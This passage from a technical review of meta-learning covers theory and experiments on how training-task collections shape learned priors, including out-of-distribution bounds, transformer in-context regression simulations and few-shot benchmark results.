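Whether a new task meets the assumption is partly a matter of judgement. Baxter considers it fairly clear which tasks belong together in speech or face recognition, but less clear in medicine. A doctor may be able to judge this better than someone who has only the data.

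One part of the theory holds for any task. Given enough examples of the new task, the error of a solution from ℋ on those examples is close to its true error, so a practitioner can at least find out if ℋ contains nothing suitable. But with the same ε and δ, the theorem requires more than 28,000 examples, far more than are usually available for a new task.

### What a learned prior costs outside its environment

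A simple case shows how much accuracy is at stake. Suppose each task is to estimate one number, such as a drug's effect in one hospital, from noisy measurements with a variance of 1. In the training environment, the true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. As the previous section showed, an ideal meta-learner takes this distribution as its prior. After *m* measurements with average ȳ, its estimate is *m*ȳ/(*m* + 1), which pulls the average towards 0. If the true value is *a*, the expected squared error is

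$$\Big(\frac{a}{m+1}\Big)^2+\frac{m}{(m+1)^2}=\frac{a^2+m}{(m+1)^2}.$$

The first term comes from the pull towards 0 and the second from the noise. The plain average has no such pull, and its error is 1/*m*. The table compares the two estimators, including on a new task with a true value of 4. The environment would produce a value at least this extreme only about once in 16,000 tasks.

| Examples | Plain average | Learned prior, tasks from the environment | Learned prior, true value of 4 |
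|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.25 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 99 | 0.0101 | 0.0100 | 0.0115 |

With one example, the prior halves the error on tasks from the environment and more than quadruples it on the unusual task. Both effects shrink as examples accumulate, so the prior matters most when examples are few, which is when people use meta-learning. With one example, the plain average would be the better choice if more than about 13% of new tasks had a true value of 4. With nine examples, that threshold drops to about 7%, because the benefit on tasks from the environment shrinks faster than the harm on the unusual task.

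Even for tasks from the environment, the prior beats the plain average only when *a*² is less than 2 + 1/*m*. With one example, the true value must be between −1.73 and 1.73, and 8% of the environment's tasks fall outside that range.

The learner is also overconfident on the unusual task. After one example, its reported variance is 0.5 whatever the measurement, but its expected squared error is 4.25. The measurement can still give a warning. Under the prior, 95% of first measurements fall between −2.77 and 2.77, and a task with a true value of 4 produces one outside this range 89% of the time. A practitioner can run a similar check on any meta-learner that outputs probabilities by looking for context examples to which it gave unusually low probability. The check is less reliable with a real network, whose probabilities for rare data may be far off. A warning also doesn't show which prior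 would have been better.

### Solutions with no prior probability

In the worked example, more data eventually correct the mistake because a normal distribution gives some probability to every interval, including those around 4. Some other priors give zero probability to a whole set of solutions. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the data, so the set's probability stays at zero whatever the data, and an exact Bayesian learner can never settle on a solution in it.

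Suppose the true values in the training environment had been spread evenly between −2 and 2. For the task with a true value of 4, the estimate would then approach 2 as examples accumulate, and the squared error would approach 4. After 99 examples, the learner's standard deviation would be about 0.005, even though its estimate would be wrong by about 2. Baxter makes the corresponding point without Bayes' rule, that a learner cannot find a good solution with any amount of data if its hypothesis space doesn't contain one.

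An expert who writes a synthetic task generator can avoid this problem with little effect on ordinary tasks. For example, if true values in the original environment have a variance of 1, the expert can give 5% of the artificial tasks true values with a variance of 25 instead. If nine measurements of a new task average 4, the estimate is now 3.95, compared with 3.60 under the original prior. For an ordinary task with a single measurement of 1, the estimate only changes from 0.50 to 0.51. The expert needs to know only that unusual tasks might occur, not where they will lie. But this works only for tasks that the generator can produce. If it produces only straight lines, a wider range of slopes will not give any probability to a wave.

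The argument strictly applies only to exact Bayesian learners. Real networks such as Agarwal and colleagues' transformer can sometimes handle tasks outside their training collection. MAML can too if its inner loop runs for long enough on enough examples, but neither is guaranteed to.

### When a learned representation serves new tasks

The error in the worked example came from a preference for particular values. A learner can avoid such a preference by taking only a set of features from the training tasks and fitting everything else to the new data. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, analyse this approach. They assume that every task has the form *f*ⱼ(*h*(*x*)), where *h* turns the input into a few features that all tasks share, and *f*ⱼ turns the features into an answer for task *j*. The learner first fits *h* and all the *f*ⱼ to *n* training tasks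 with *m* examples each. It then keeps *h* and fits a new function *f*₀ to *m*₀ examples of the new task. Apart from constants and logarithms, its error exceeds that of the best possible predictor by at most

$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{H})+n\,C(\mathcal{F})}{nm}}+\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{F})}{m_0}}.$$

In this formula, ℋ is the class of possible feature maps *h*, ℱ is the class of possible task functions *f*ⱼ, and *C* measures how complex a class is. The number ν measures one form of task diversity, namely how well the training tasks cover the features.

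Unlike Baxter, Tripuraneni and colleagues do not assume that tasks come from a probability distribution. The new task can be one that the training environment would never produce, as long as it uses the same features and *f*₀ belongs to ℱ.

To see why coverage matters, suppose each answer is a weighted sum of two features, and two training tasks have weights of (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), so the second feature has little effect on either. If the learner gets that feature wrong in a way that no choice of weights can repair, with a mean squared error of *e*, the average training error rises by only 0.01*e*. On a new task with weights of (0, 1), the error rises by the full *e*. A training error of 0.001, which is easy to miss, could therefore mean an error of 0.1 on the new task. With training weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same training error could mean an error of at most 0.002. Adding a thousand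 more tasks like (1, 0.1) would not help much, because they also give the second feature little weight.

This amplification appears in the bound as the factor 1/ν. If ν falls from 0.5 to 0.01, keeping the first term the same takes 2,500 times as many examples per training task. When ν is large, a few tasks with plenty of data can be enough. Tripuraneni and colleagues contrast this with a framework by Maurer and colleagues, in which tasks are sampled from an environment and the corresponding term shrinks only as the number of tasks grows. They also report that Du and colleagues reached similarly fast rates in 2020, but only for squared error and linear *f*ⱼ. These results suggest that an expert who helps choose the training tasks should make sure each factor known to matter plays a substantial part in at least some of them.

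A practitioner can check some of the assumptions better than others. The theorem requires the inputs to have the same distribution in every task. A practitioner can test this without outcomes from the new hospital, for example by comparing the ages of its patients with those in the training hospitals. The value of ν depends on the unknown true functions, but in a linear model the fitted weights give an estimate of it, and a feature with small weights in every task is a warning sign.

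Checking that the new task depends only on the shared features is harder. The training tasks cannot reveal a factor that none of them used, and if the new task depends on one, the error on that task may never fall below a certain level, much as in the zero-probability case. An expert in the field may know of such a factor anyway. The theorem also assumes that training finds the functions with the lowest possible error, which is generally impossible to confirm for a deep network.

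Datta, Hengartner and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Insight into Meta-Learning via Predictor Subspace Characterization*, relax the requirement that tasks share their features exactly. In their linear model, the coefficients of task *s* are

$$\beta_s = Z a_s + e_s,$$

where *Z* defines a shared subspace with *k* of the *p* possible dimensions, *a*ₛ is the task's position within it, and *e*ₛ is a random deviation with variance φ in every direction outside it. They call φ the task diversity, although its effect is nearly the opposite of that of ν. Tasks that spread out within the shared subspace make it easier to learn, while tasks that stray outside it make it harder.

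The share of the coefficients' variance within the subspace is *k*/(*k* + φ(*p* − *k*)). With 5 shared dimensions out of 100, this is 84% for φ = 0.01, 34% for φ = 0.1 and 10% for φ = 0.5. Small deviations add up because they can occur in 95 directions. Datta and colleagues report, from proofs and simulations, that prediction on new tasks depends on how well the learner recovers the subspace, which in turn depends on this share, the number of tasks and the number of examples per task.

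Since φ is greater than zero, the learner never rules out a deviation, but it may need many examples to learn one. If φ is 0.01 and each example measures one outside coefficient directly, with a noise variance of 1, the learner needs 100 examples before it gives the data as much weight as the prior. In this model, the new task also comes from the same normal distribution as the training tasks, so the results do not extend to a task that deviates far more than the others did.

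The method estimates φ and the subspace together with their uncertainty, so a practitioner can judge how much the training tasks have in common. The analyst can also set the hyperprior in advance to favour a particular subspace, with a chosen strength κ. An expert could specify that subspace by naming a few combinations of measurements that usually matter. As with other hyperpriors, the influence fades as informative training tasks accumulate.

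### Bounds for a changed environment

The simplest bound for a changed environment assumes that losses lie between 0 and 1, and that a share *q* of the new tasks comes from outside the training environment while the rest are as before. The average loss can then rise by at most *q*. A doctor who expects 5% of future cases to be of an unfamiliar kind can expect the average loss to rise by at most 0.05, but the loss on the unfamiliar cases themselves could still be as high as 1.

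Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, measures the change by how far apart the two environments are ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution). When the examples are independent, the gap between the average loss on the training data and the expected loss in the new environment is at most

$$\sqrt{2\sigma^2 D}+\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2 I_1}{nm}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2 I_2}{nm}}.$$

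*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of examples in the old and new environments. *I*₁ measures how strongly the learned settings depend on the training data, and *I*₂ how strongly the solutions to the individual tasks depend on their own examples. The number σ² reflects how much the loss can vary, and is 1/4 for losses between 0 and 1. More data can reduce the second and third terms but not the first.

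The first term grows quickly. If each example is a measurement with a standard deviation of 1 and the new environment shifts its mean by *d*, the term equals *d*/2. A shift of 0.2 allows the loss to rise by 0.1, and a shift of 2 makes the bound useless, because the loss cannot exceed 1. For the task with a true value of 4, the term is about 2, however many examples the learner receives. The actual error on that task fell from 4.25 with one example to 0.25 with nine. The bound does not reflect this improvement because it depends only on the distance between the environments, not on how the learner adapts.

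The divergence also depends on the direction of the change. It is infinite if the training environment can produce examples that the new environment cannot. The bound can therefore be infinite when a learner is trained on many kinds of task and then used on only one of them, even though its training included that kind.

Liu derives a separate bound for this case, which sums a term for every training task but divides only by the number of relevant tasks. Suppose the collection grows from 1,000 tasks to 10,000 while only 100 are relevant. Even if the average term halves, the bound becomes five times as large. Liu takes the bound to indicate that adding weakly related tasks brings limited benefit, although a larger bound does not prove that the error grows.

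Liu's main application is meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent chooses a series of actions to earn rewards in each task. There the divergence is at most the sum of three parts, which measure changes in the starting situation, the effects of actions and the rewards. If a robot moves to a more slippery floor, for instance, only the effects of its actions change, so the other two parts are zero. Liu presents this separation as an advantage over earlier bounds that combine all the changes.

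The resulting numbers can still be very pessimistic. The parts for actions and rewards take the divergence at the worst combination of situation and action, even if the robot never meets that combination, and multiply it by the number of steps. A divergence of 0.0001 per step becomes 0.01 over 100 steps, which allows a loss of 14% of the maximum long-run reward. Liu acknowledges that the divergence can be unbounded. If each action earns a non-random reward, any change to that reward makes the divergence infinite.

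Measuring *D* directly would take a lot of data from the new environment, and anyone who had that much could add the new tasks to the training collection instead. An engineer who knows that only the floor has changed can set two of the three parts to zero without any data. The engineer would still have to estimate how much the floor changes the effect of every action in every situation to complete the calculation.

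## Simulations with a known task distribution

Trained networks can differ from the ideal learners of the theory. The size of the difference is hard to measure with real data, because nobody can write down the distribution that produces hospitals or bird species. In a simulation, the experimenter writes the distribution as a program, and can then calculate the best possible prediction for any context set and compare it with a trained network's prediction. The experimenter can also change the collection of training tasks while keeping everything else fixed.

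### Two exact predictors

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used this approach to test how closely a transformer keeps to its training tasks. Each task is a vector *w* of eight weights, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An example consists of eight random inputs *x* and an output *y* = *w*ᵀ*x* plus noise with variance σ² = 0.25. The transformer receives 16 examples of one task in a row and predicts each output from the examples before it.

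The researchers drew *M* tasks before training and trained only on those, with fresh inputs and noise each time. Their base model had 8 layers and trained for 500,000 steps on 256 sequences per step, or 128 million sequences in total. That is about 3,900 sequences per task when *M* is 2¹⁵ (32,768).

By the earlier derivation, a network that minimised its training loss exactly would average these *M* tasks, weighted by how well each one fits the context. For linear regression, it would predict *ŵ*ᵀ*x* with

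$$\hat w_{\text{discrete}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-w_i^{\top}x_j)^2\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-w_l^{\top}x_j)^2\big)}\;w_i .$$

With σ² = 0.25, a task whose squared errors add up to 1 more than another's gets about a seventh of the other's weight.

The researchers then tested the network on new tasks from the same normal distribution. These are not out-of-environment tasks, since the environment could easily have produced them, but they have zero prior probability under the discrete predictor. The best predictor for them is ridge regression, which uses the whole normal distribution as its prior:

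$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y .$$

Here the rows of *X* are the inputs in the context, *y* is the list of their outputs, and the term σ²*I* pulls the weights slightly towards zero.

In the earlier example with training slopes of 1, 2 and 3, if 16 measurements at *x* = 1 average 2.4, the discrete predictor gives 2.00 and ridge regression gives 2.36.

### How many tasks a network needs

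With up to about 2⁶ (64) training tasks, the transformer behaved like the discrete predictor. It was close to optimal on its training tasks but did much worse than ridge regression on new ones. With more training tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, and it began to do much better than the discrete predictor on new tasks. Its training loss was then higher than the discrete predictor's would have been, so it no longer fully minimised its training objective.

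To locate a threshold in the number of training tasks, Raventós and colleagues gave the network more sequences from the same tasks. With up to 2¹⁴ tasks, the extra training tied the network more closely to the fixed list of tasks. From 2¹⁵ tasks onwards, it brought the network closer to ridge regression, on both new and old tasks. The threshold for the base model therefore lies between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, and it was the same whether the researchers doubled the number of sequences per step or the number of steps.

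At this point, the collection is still far too sparse for the discrete predictor. By a rough calculation, a typical new task is about 0.9 away from the nearest of 32,768 training tasks, or a third of the typical length of a task vector. Halving that distance would take 2⁸ = 256 times as many tasks in 8 dimensions, and about four billion times as many in 32. The transformer's threshold grew far more slowly, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks for 8 dimensions to 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32, so it only doubled each time the number of dimensions did.

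Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformer might simply store its training tasks imprecisely, which would smooth out the list. They replaced each training task in the discrete predictor with a small normal distribution around it, choosing the width that worked best on new tasks. From 2¹³ training tasks onwards, the transformer still did better than this smoothed predictor.

What the network assumes about tasks between the ones it trained on also depends on the training tasks. When the researchers drew the weights from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one, the threshold was again between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks. Above it, the network's performance approached that of a network trained on unlimited Laplace tasks. A large enough collection of tasks therefore still determines the learned prior, but the network treats the collection as a sample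 from a distribution, not as a complete list of possible tasks.

### How far apart the tasks must be

The number of training tasks does not measure how different they are from each other. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) therefore varied the spread of the training tasks and tested networks on tasks that the training environment could never produce.

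They used ten weights per task and fixed the length of the weight vector at 1, so every task is a point on the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere. The training tasks all came from a cap around one pole, containing every point within an angle φ of it. A cap with φ = 90° is half the sphere, and one with φ = 180° is all of it. The researchers trained networks on 12 caps, from 15° to 180°, drawing a new task from the cap for every sequence. They then tested the networks on tasks from narrow bands at all distances from the pole, with 50 examples per test.

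Below about 120°, the networks specialised. They did well on new tasks inside their cap and worse outside it, although from 45° upwards they had some success beyond the edge. Above that threshold of about 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, including at the opposite pole. When Goddard and colleagues added noise with a variance of 0.25 to the outputs, the transition moved to about 135°.

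An exact Bayesian learner's prior rules out every task outside the cap, so at best it could choose the point on the cap closest to the true task. For a 120° cap and a task at 175°, that point is 55° away, which gives a squared error of about 0.85 however many examples there are. The networks near and above the transition had much lower errors, so they cannot have learned the exact Bayesian solution for their training tasks.

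These networks generalised to tasks that were very different from any in training, but such tasks make up a somewhat smaller share of the whole space than the angle suggests. In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a 120° cap contains 94% of all possible tasks. A 105° cap, which is still in the specialised range, contains 78%. Coverage alone does not explain the transition, however, because Goddard and colleagues found it at about the same angle in three dimensions, where a 120° cap contains only 75% of the sphere.

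Similar transitions also appeared in other kinds of problem. In a classification task, the transition angle was about 135°. In a nonlinear regression with 12 weights, it was about 60° when all the weights came from one sphere and about 135° when each layer's weights came from a separate sphere. The functions had the same form in both regression cases, so the angle depends partly on how the experimenter chooses to describe the space of tasks.

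#### Combining number and spread

In these experiments, the supply of tasks within each cap was unlimited. Goddard and colleagues next limited it, and trained a network for every combination of 12 angles and 10 collection sizes, from 4 to 2,048 tasks. They repeated the whole grid four times, which makes 480 networks. Counting a normalised error below 0.01 as success, they found three regimes:

- With too few tasks, the network failed on new tasks even inside its cap.
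- With many tasks from a narrow cap, it succeeded on new tasks inside the cap and failed outside.
- With many tasks from a wide cap, it succeeded in both places.

The boundary for success outside the cap runs diagonally across the grid, so the effect of the number of tasks depends on their spread. Inside the cap, small collections of tasks did worst when the cap was wide, perhaps because the same number of tasks was then spread more thinly. An expert who could supply only a fixed number of tasks would face a similar choice between covering a narrow field well and a broad one thinly.

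The largest collections in this grid have far fewer tasks than Raventós and colleagues' threshold of 2¹⁴, but the numbers are not comparable because the studies measured different things. Goddard and colleagues measured whether the error was low after a fixed amount of training, about 7 million sequences, while Raventós and colleagues measured whether more training would help or hurt.

#### What specialised networks gain

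A narrow collection also has advantages. Networks trained on caps of up to about 90° did better than ordinary least squares inside their caps when there were few examples. Least squares uses no prior, and it needs ten noise-free examples to determine ten weights.

The error with no examples is easy to calculate. A learner trained on a 15° cap can guess the pole, which gives a squared error of at most 0.07 on any task in the cap. A learner without a preferred direction has to guess zero for every weight, which gives an error of 1. But if the true task is at the opposite pole, guessing the original pole gives an error of 4. With long contexts, the network trained on the 15° cap lost its advantage and did worse than least squares, even on tasks from its own cap.

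### Why a network stops memorising

In these experiments, a network can end up with a higher training loss than it could have reached. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The researchers call the discrete predictor "memorising" and the one that uses the full distribution "generalising". The memorising predictor has the lower loss on the training tasks, but it has to store every task. The generalising predictor, ridge regression, is one short formula however many tasks there are.

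Wurgaft and colleagues treat the trained network as a weighted average of the two predictors. The weights follow from

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{memorising})}{\Pr(\text{generalising})}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(M)-\Delta K(M)^{\beta}.$$

- *N* is the number of training steps.
- Δ*L*(*M*) is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the *M* training tasks.
- Δ*K*(*M*)^β is the difference in complexity between the predictors, where β controls how heavily complexity counts.
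- α and γ control how quickly training adds evidence.

Like the earlier comparison between two candidate priors, the equation has one term for the initial preference and one for the evidence. Here, however, the initial preference is a bias towards simple solutions, which comes from the network and its training procedure and acts as an implicit hyperprior that no expert chose.

Early in training, *N* is small and the complexity term dominates, so the network generalises. With more training, the evidence for the memorising predictor builds up and can eventually outweigh its complexity, at which point the network switches to memorising. Adding tasks delays this switch, since a longer list of tasks is more complex and also tends to bring the two predictors' losses closer together. If α were 0.5, for example, either doubling the complexity term or halving the difference in loss would quadruple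 the number of steps before the switch.

To test the equation, the researchers trained transformers on linear regression, a classification problem and a guessing game. In the game, each task is an urn with unknown proportions of different balls, and the network predicts the next ball from those drawn so far. For each configuration, they fitted α, β and γ to 80% of the combinations of training length and number of tasks, and kept the rest for testing. The fit was very good. In linear regression, for instance, the equation explained an average of 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions.

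The networks also switched from generalising to memorising at intermediate numbers of tasks, as the equation implies. The switch took disproportionately longer with more urns. The researchers allowed 100,000 training steps for collections of up to 128 urns, 2 million for 256 and 10 million for 512. The last two switches they observed came even later than predicted.

Some parts of the explanation are weaker. Nobody can compute a predictor's complexity exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it from the size of a compressed file of its code and data. This did not work well in three of the classification configurations, where they multiplied the generalising predictor's file size by five to get a good fit. The equation also covers only predictions on the training tasks and assumes that the network chooses between just two predictors, so it does not describe a network that succeeds outside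 its cap. A preference for simplicity might explain that case too, since a rule for the whole sphere is simpler than one that also has to represent the cap's edge, but the experiments did not test this.

#### Does generalisation last?

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute Raventós and colleagues' conclusion that, above the threshold, more training only brings the network closer to ridge regression. In their own regression experiments with 256 and 512 tasks, the network kept getting closer to ridge regression but approached the memorising predictor faster. They expect that the network would move away from ridge regression if training continued long enough.

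These runs do not settle the matter. Wurgaft and colleagues counted 256 and 512 tasks as above the threshold because the networks still generalised after 100,000 steps, or 12.8 million sequences. For a small model with embeddings of the same width, Raventós and colleagues placed the threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. They trained some of these models on about a billion sequences. The distance to ridge regression fell throughout training above the threshold, but below it the distance fell at first and then rose. If the same threshold applied to Wurgaft and colleagues' networks, 512 tasks would be below it, and a later return to memorising would not be surprising. It may not apply, though, because the two groups used different noise levels and architectures.

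The disagreement may matter little in practice for large collections of tasks. According to Wurgaft and colleagues' own equation, the time until the switch can approach infinity when there are so many tasks that the two predictors make nearly the same predictions.

### What the engineer's settings change

If a network's built-in biases affect what it learns from a list of tasks, an engineer can change the result without changing the tasks. One way is weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights a little at every training step. Raventós and colleagues found that stronger weight decay consistently lowered the number of tasks the network needed to start generalising. But it also made predictions above that threshold less accurate and less like those of ridge regression.

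Larger networks can hold longer lists. In the small model, adding layers or widening the embeddings raised the threshold, but in the base model, wider embeddings made no difference. Raventós and colleagues suggest that capacity matters only up to a point. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that networks with wider internal layers memorised more, and in their equation the penalty for complexity fell as the width grew.

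The table compares these effects with the effects on the angle in Goddard and colleagues' experiments. A dash means that the researchers did not vary that setting on its own.

| Change | Number of tasks needed (Raventós and colleagues) | Angle needed (Goddard and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| More weight decay | Falls | – |
| Wider embeddings | Rises in the small model, no change in the base model | – |
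| More layers | Rises in the small model | No change between 2 and 10 layers |
| More dimensions per task | Rises roughly in proportion | No change |
| Noisier outputs | – | Rises from about 120° to about 135° |

Optimisation details can matter as much as network size. In one of Wurgaft and colleagues' regression experiments, the step size rose over a warm-up period and then slowly fell. The network moved towards memorising, as the equation predicted, when the warm-up lasted 500 steps, but largely failed to do so when it lasted 5,000, although the tasks and the loss were the same.

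The training tasks therefore determine the learned prior almost completely when there are few of them. With larger collections, the same tasks can lead to different priors, depending on the size of the network, the weight decay and the length of training. An expert can use these settings to influence how closely the prior follows the training tasks, which is useful if the expert suspects that the tasks are unrepresentative. But the settings give only coarse control, and adjusting the weight decay cannot express the belief that a drug works less well in older patients.

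### A model simple enough to solve

For a full transformer, nobody can yet derive the threshold from the tasks. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, instead analyse linear attention, a simplified transformer layer. With suitable starting weights, their single-layer model reduces to

$$\hat y=x^{\top}\Gamma c,\qquad c=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}y_i x_i ,$$

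where *m* is the number of examples and Γ is a matrix that the model learns from the training tasks. The vector *c* is a crude estimate of the task's weights, and Γ corrects it.

Kwon and colleagues draw the training tasks from several subspaces, each containing only some of the possible directions of *w*. They conclude that the trained model generalises to every task in the span of these subspaces, meaning every sum of training directions, including combinations that never occur in training. The model cannot generalise to directions outside the span.

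A short calculation shows why. For standard normal inputs, the squared error is smallest when

$$\Gamma=\Sigma\Big[\big(1+\tfrac1m\big)\Sigma+\tfrac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma+\sigma^2}{m}\,I\Big]^{-1},\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}[ww^{\top}].$$

This formula depends on the task environment only through Σ, which measures how strongly the tasks use each direction on average. Σ does not show which combinations never came up.

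Suppose tasks have four inputs. Half of the training tasks use inputs 1 and 2, the other half use inputs 1 and 3, and none use input 4. Each weight in use has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With 50 noise-free examples, Γ keeps 94% of the estimated weight for input 1, 91% for inputs 2 and 3, and nothing for input 4. If a new task uses inputs 2 and 3 together, the model recovers about 91% of each weight on average, even though no training task combined them. An exact Bayesian learner would have ruled this task out. If a new task uses input 4, the model gives that input zero weight however many examples it receives.

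The linear model generalises here because it is too simple to represent the gaps in its training environment, whereas full transformers can represent much more. Every cap in Goddard and colleagues' experiments, even the 15° one, contains tasks that together span all ten dimensions, but the networks trained on narrow caps still specialised. So although Kwon and colleagues report that their results extend to nonlinear transformers, covering the span is not always enough for a network to generalise. It may still be necessary, since Goddard and colleagues mention a 2025 experiment by Hill and colleagues in which transformers failed on linear tasks at right angles to all those in training.

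The mix of tasks also affects how quickly the model learns. Training loss often stays flat for a long time before it drops suddenly. Kwon and colleagues show that in their model this plateau is the time needed to learn the directions that all tasks share. Splitting the tasks into overlapping groups makes the plateau shorter than drawing every task from the whole span. If training is limited, the grouping could therefore determine whether a network learns the shared structure at all.

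### From toy regression to real domains

All four papers mainly study very simple problems, and their thresholds do not translate into advice such as "collect data from 20,000 hospitals". Even within one kind of regression, the threshold depends on the size of the network, the weight decay and the number of dimensions. For a real domain, nobody knows how many dimensions the tasks vary in.

The simulations also use much more data. At 2¹⁵ tasks, Raventós and colleagues' base model received over 60,000 fresh examples of each task during training, whereas a hospital has one fixed set of records. As the theory showed, a fixed dataset leaves much of a network's behaviour undetermined, so the balance between memorising and generalising could be quite different with hospital records.

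The spread of real tasks is also hard to measure. The angle between two vectors is a natural measure for linear functions, but Goddard and colleagues acknowledge that it is less clear how to compare more general tasks. They found two different angles for the same nonlinear functions, which suggests that the choice of measure matters. A cardiologist could probably say which hospitals treat similar patients, but this would not give an angle to compare with 120°.

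In most of these experiments, only the weights *w* change between training and testing, while the inputs keep the same distribution. Real domains often change in several ways at once. Goddard and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers failed when the distribution of the inputs shifted. They also trained networks on inputs from a cap and again found a transition, at about 105°, but it was much less clean.

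Finally, the simulated tasks are random draws. No expert selects them or describes them to the network, although simulations with informed neural processes do include descriptions. The experiments show that the choice of tasks can change what a network assumes, but they do not test whether an expert would choose better tasks than a random draw, or how an expert would recognise a collection that is too narrow.

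## Benchmark studies on real data

Because the task environment behind real data is unknown, researchers compare trained networks with simpler methods, such as an ordinary classifier or a network with random weights, rather than with an exact predictor. They also have to decide which tasks count as new, usually by holding back a whole dataset or one kind of task from training.

### From general photographs to birds

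Many early tests of meta-learning used few-shot image classification, in which a system receives a few labelled images of each of several new classes and must sort other images into those classes. The new classes normally came from the same dataset as the training classes. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) considered this unrealistic and added a test on a different dataset in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*.

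In one study, researchers trained networks on mini-ImageNet, a collection of 100 general object classes with 600 photographs each, and tested them on 50 bird species from another collection. In each of 600 test tasks, a network received five photographs of each of five species and then classified 16 more photographs of each species. Random guessing would be 20% accurate.

The researchers compared four meta-learners with an ordinary method that does not use few-shot tasks in its initial training. This method trains one network to recognise all the training classes, freezes its features and fits a new linear classifier to the 25 labelled photographs of the new task. The meta-learners were MAML, prototypical networks, matching networks (which compare a new image with each labelled one) and relation networks (which also learn how to compare them).

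| Method | Accuracy on birds after training on other birds (small network) | Accuracy on birds after training on general photographs (larger network) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.2% | 65.6% |
| Prototypical networks | 76.4% | 62.0% |
| Relation networks | 77.8% | 57.7% |
| Matching networks | 75.3% | 53.1% |
| MAML | 75.8% | 51.3% |

The two columns come from different networks, so only comparisons within a column are fair. After training on other birds, the meta-learners scored 11 to 14 points higher than ordinary training, although Chen and colleagues found that deeper networks greatly reduced the differences between methods. After training on general photographs, all four meta-learners scored lower than ordinary training, MAML by 14 points.

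Chen and colleagues attribute this to a lack of adaptation. Every training task came from the same dataset, so the meta-learners never had to adjust to a different kind of image. To test this explanation, they let the trained systems adapt more to each new task. They gave MAML 100 update steps instead of a few, and replaced the comparison step in matching networks with a newly trained classifier. Both methods improved markedly, especially on the birds. This fits the earlier analysis of MAML, in which a longer inner loop weakens the influence of the starting point. However, extra adaptation could make prototypical networks less accurate when the training and test classes were similar, possibly because they had been trained without it.

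Luo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again*, conclude from experiments that the training method and the adaptation method are completely separable, so engineers can choose each independently. The result for prototypical networks suggests that the two can interact. But if the separation holds even roughly, someone who receives a trained network can still choose how strongly it responds to new examples, though its features remain those it learned from the training images.

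People's assumptions also entered these experiments through the preparation of the data. Researchers randomly cropped, mirrored and recoloured the training photographs, on the assumption that an object's category stays the same after such changes. This raised the ordinary method's accuracy on mini-ImageNet by 8 percentage points, from 54.5% to 62.5%. With these changes, every method scored between 62.5% and 66.6%, so switching from the ordinary method to a meta-learner added at most 4.1 points. An ornithologist might object to the recolouring, because colour distinguishes many bird species.

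Training on tasks with more classes also helped, as Snell and colleagues had found. With the same photographs, prototypical networks reached 64.2% accuracy on mini-ImageNet after training on five-class tasks and 66.7% after training on 20-class tasks.

#### One image source or eight

Testing with a single training source cannot show whether more sources would help. *Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) therefore combined several image collections into one benchmark and examined how well meta-learners use varied sources. *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters* (2021) describes the standard procedure, which by then covered 13 collections with 600 test tasks from each. Engineers train either on ImageNet alone, a large collection of general photographs, or on ImageNet plus seven others, which contain handwritten characters, aircraft, birds, textures, drawings,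 fungi and flowers.

Only five of the test collections, including traffic signs and handwritten digits, are new in both conditions. For seven others, the larger training set contains different classes from the same collection. An improvement on fungi may therefore come from training on other fungi, so it is not clear evidence that variety helps with unfamiliar images. The eight collections also contain more images than ImageNet alone, so even an improvement on traffic signs could come from the amount of data.

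### When practice makes a learner worse

*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) tested whether practice on the wrong tasks is worse than no practice at all, which neither benchmark design shows by itself. Its meta-learner predicts whether an AI agent will succeed at a job. An agent is a language model that carries out a multi-step job, such as changing a flight booking, by taking actions and reading the results. It may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Each job is one task for the meta-learner. The context set usually contains four successful and four failed attempts, and the meta-learner predicts the outcome of other attempts at the same job.

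The jobs came from the benchmarks τ²-Bench (customer service), BFCLv3 (calling software functions) and AgentClinic (diagnosing simulated patients). Gill and colleagues recorded 50 attempts at each job by each of three language models, and held back a third of the jobs for testing. Their meta-learner works much like a prototypical network, with successes and failures as its two classes.

They trained the meta-learner on 25 pools of attempts, three times on each. The score is the probability that the meta-learner ranks a random successful attempt above a random failed one, so 0.5 is chance level. The table shows the results for pools with attempts by all three language models.

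| Test benchmark | Trained on one other benchmark | Trained on both other benchmarks | Random weights | Trained on the test benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 0.763 and 0.796 | 0.816 | 0.829 | 0.923 |
| BFCLv3 | 0.745 and 0.777 | 0.763 | 0.807 | 0.879 |
| AgentClinic | 0.617 and 0.619 | 0.623 | 0.678 | 0.793 |

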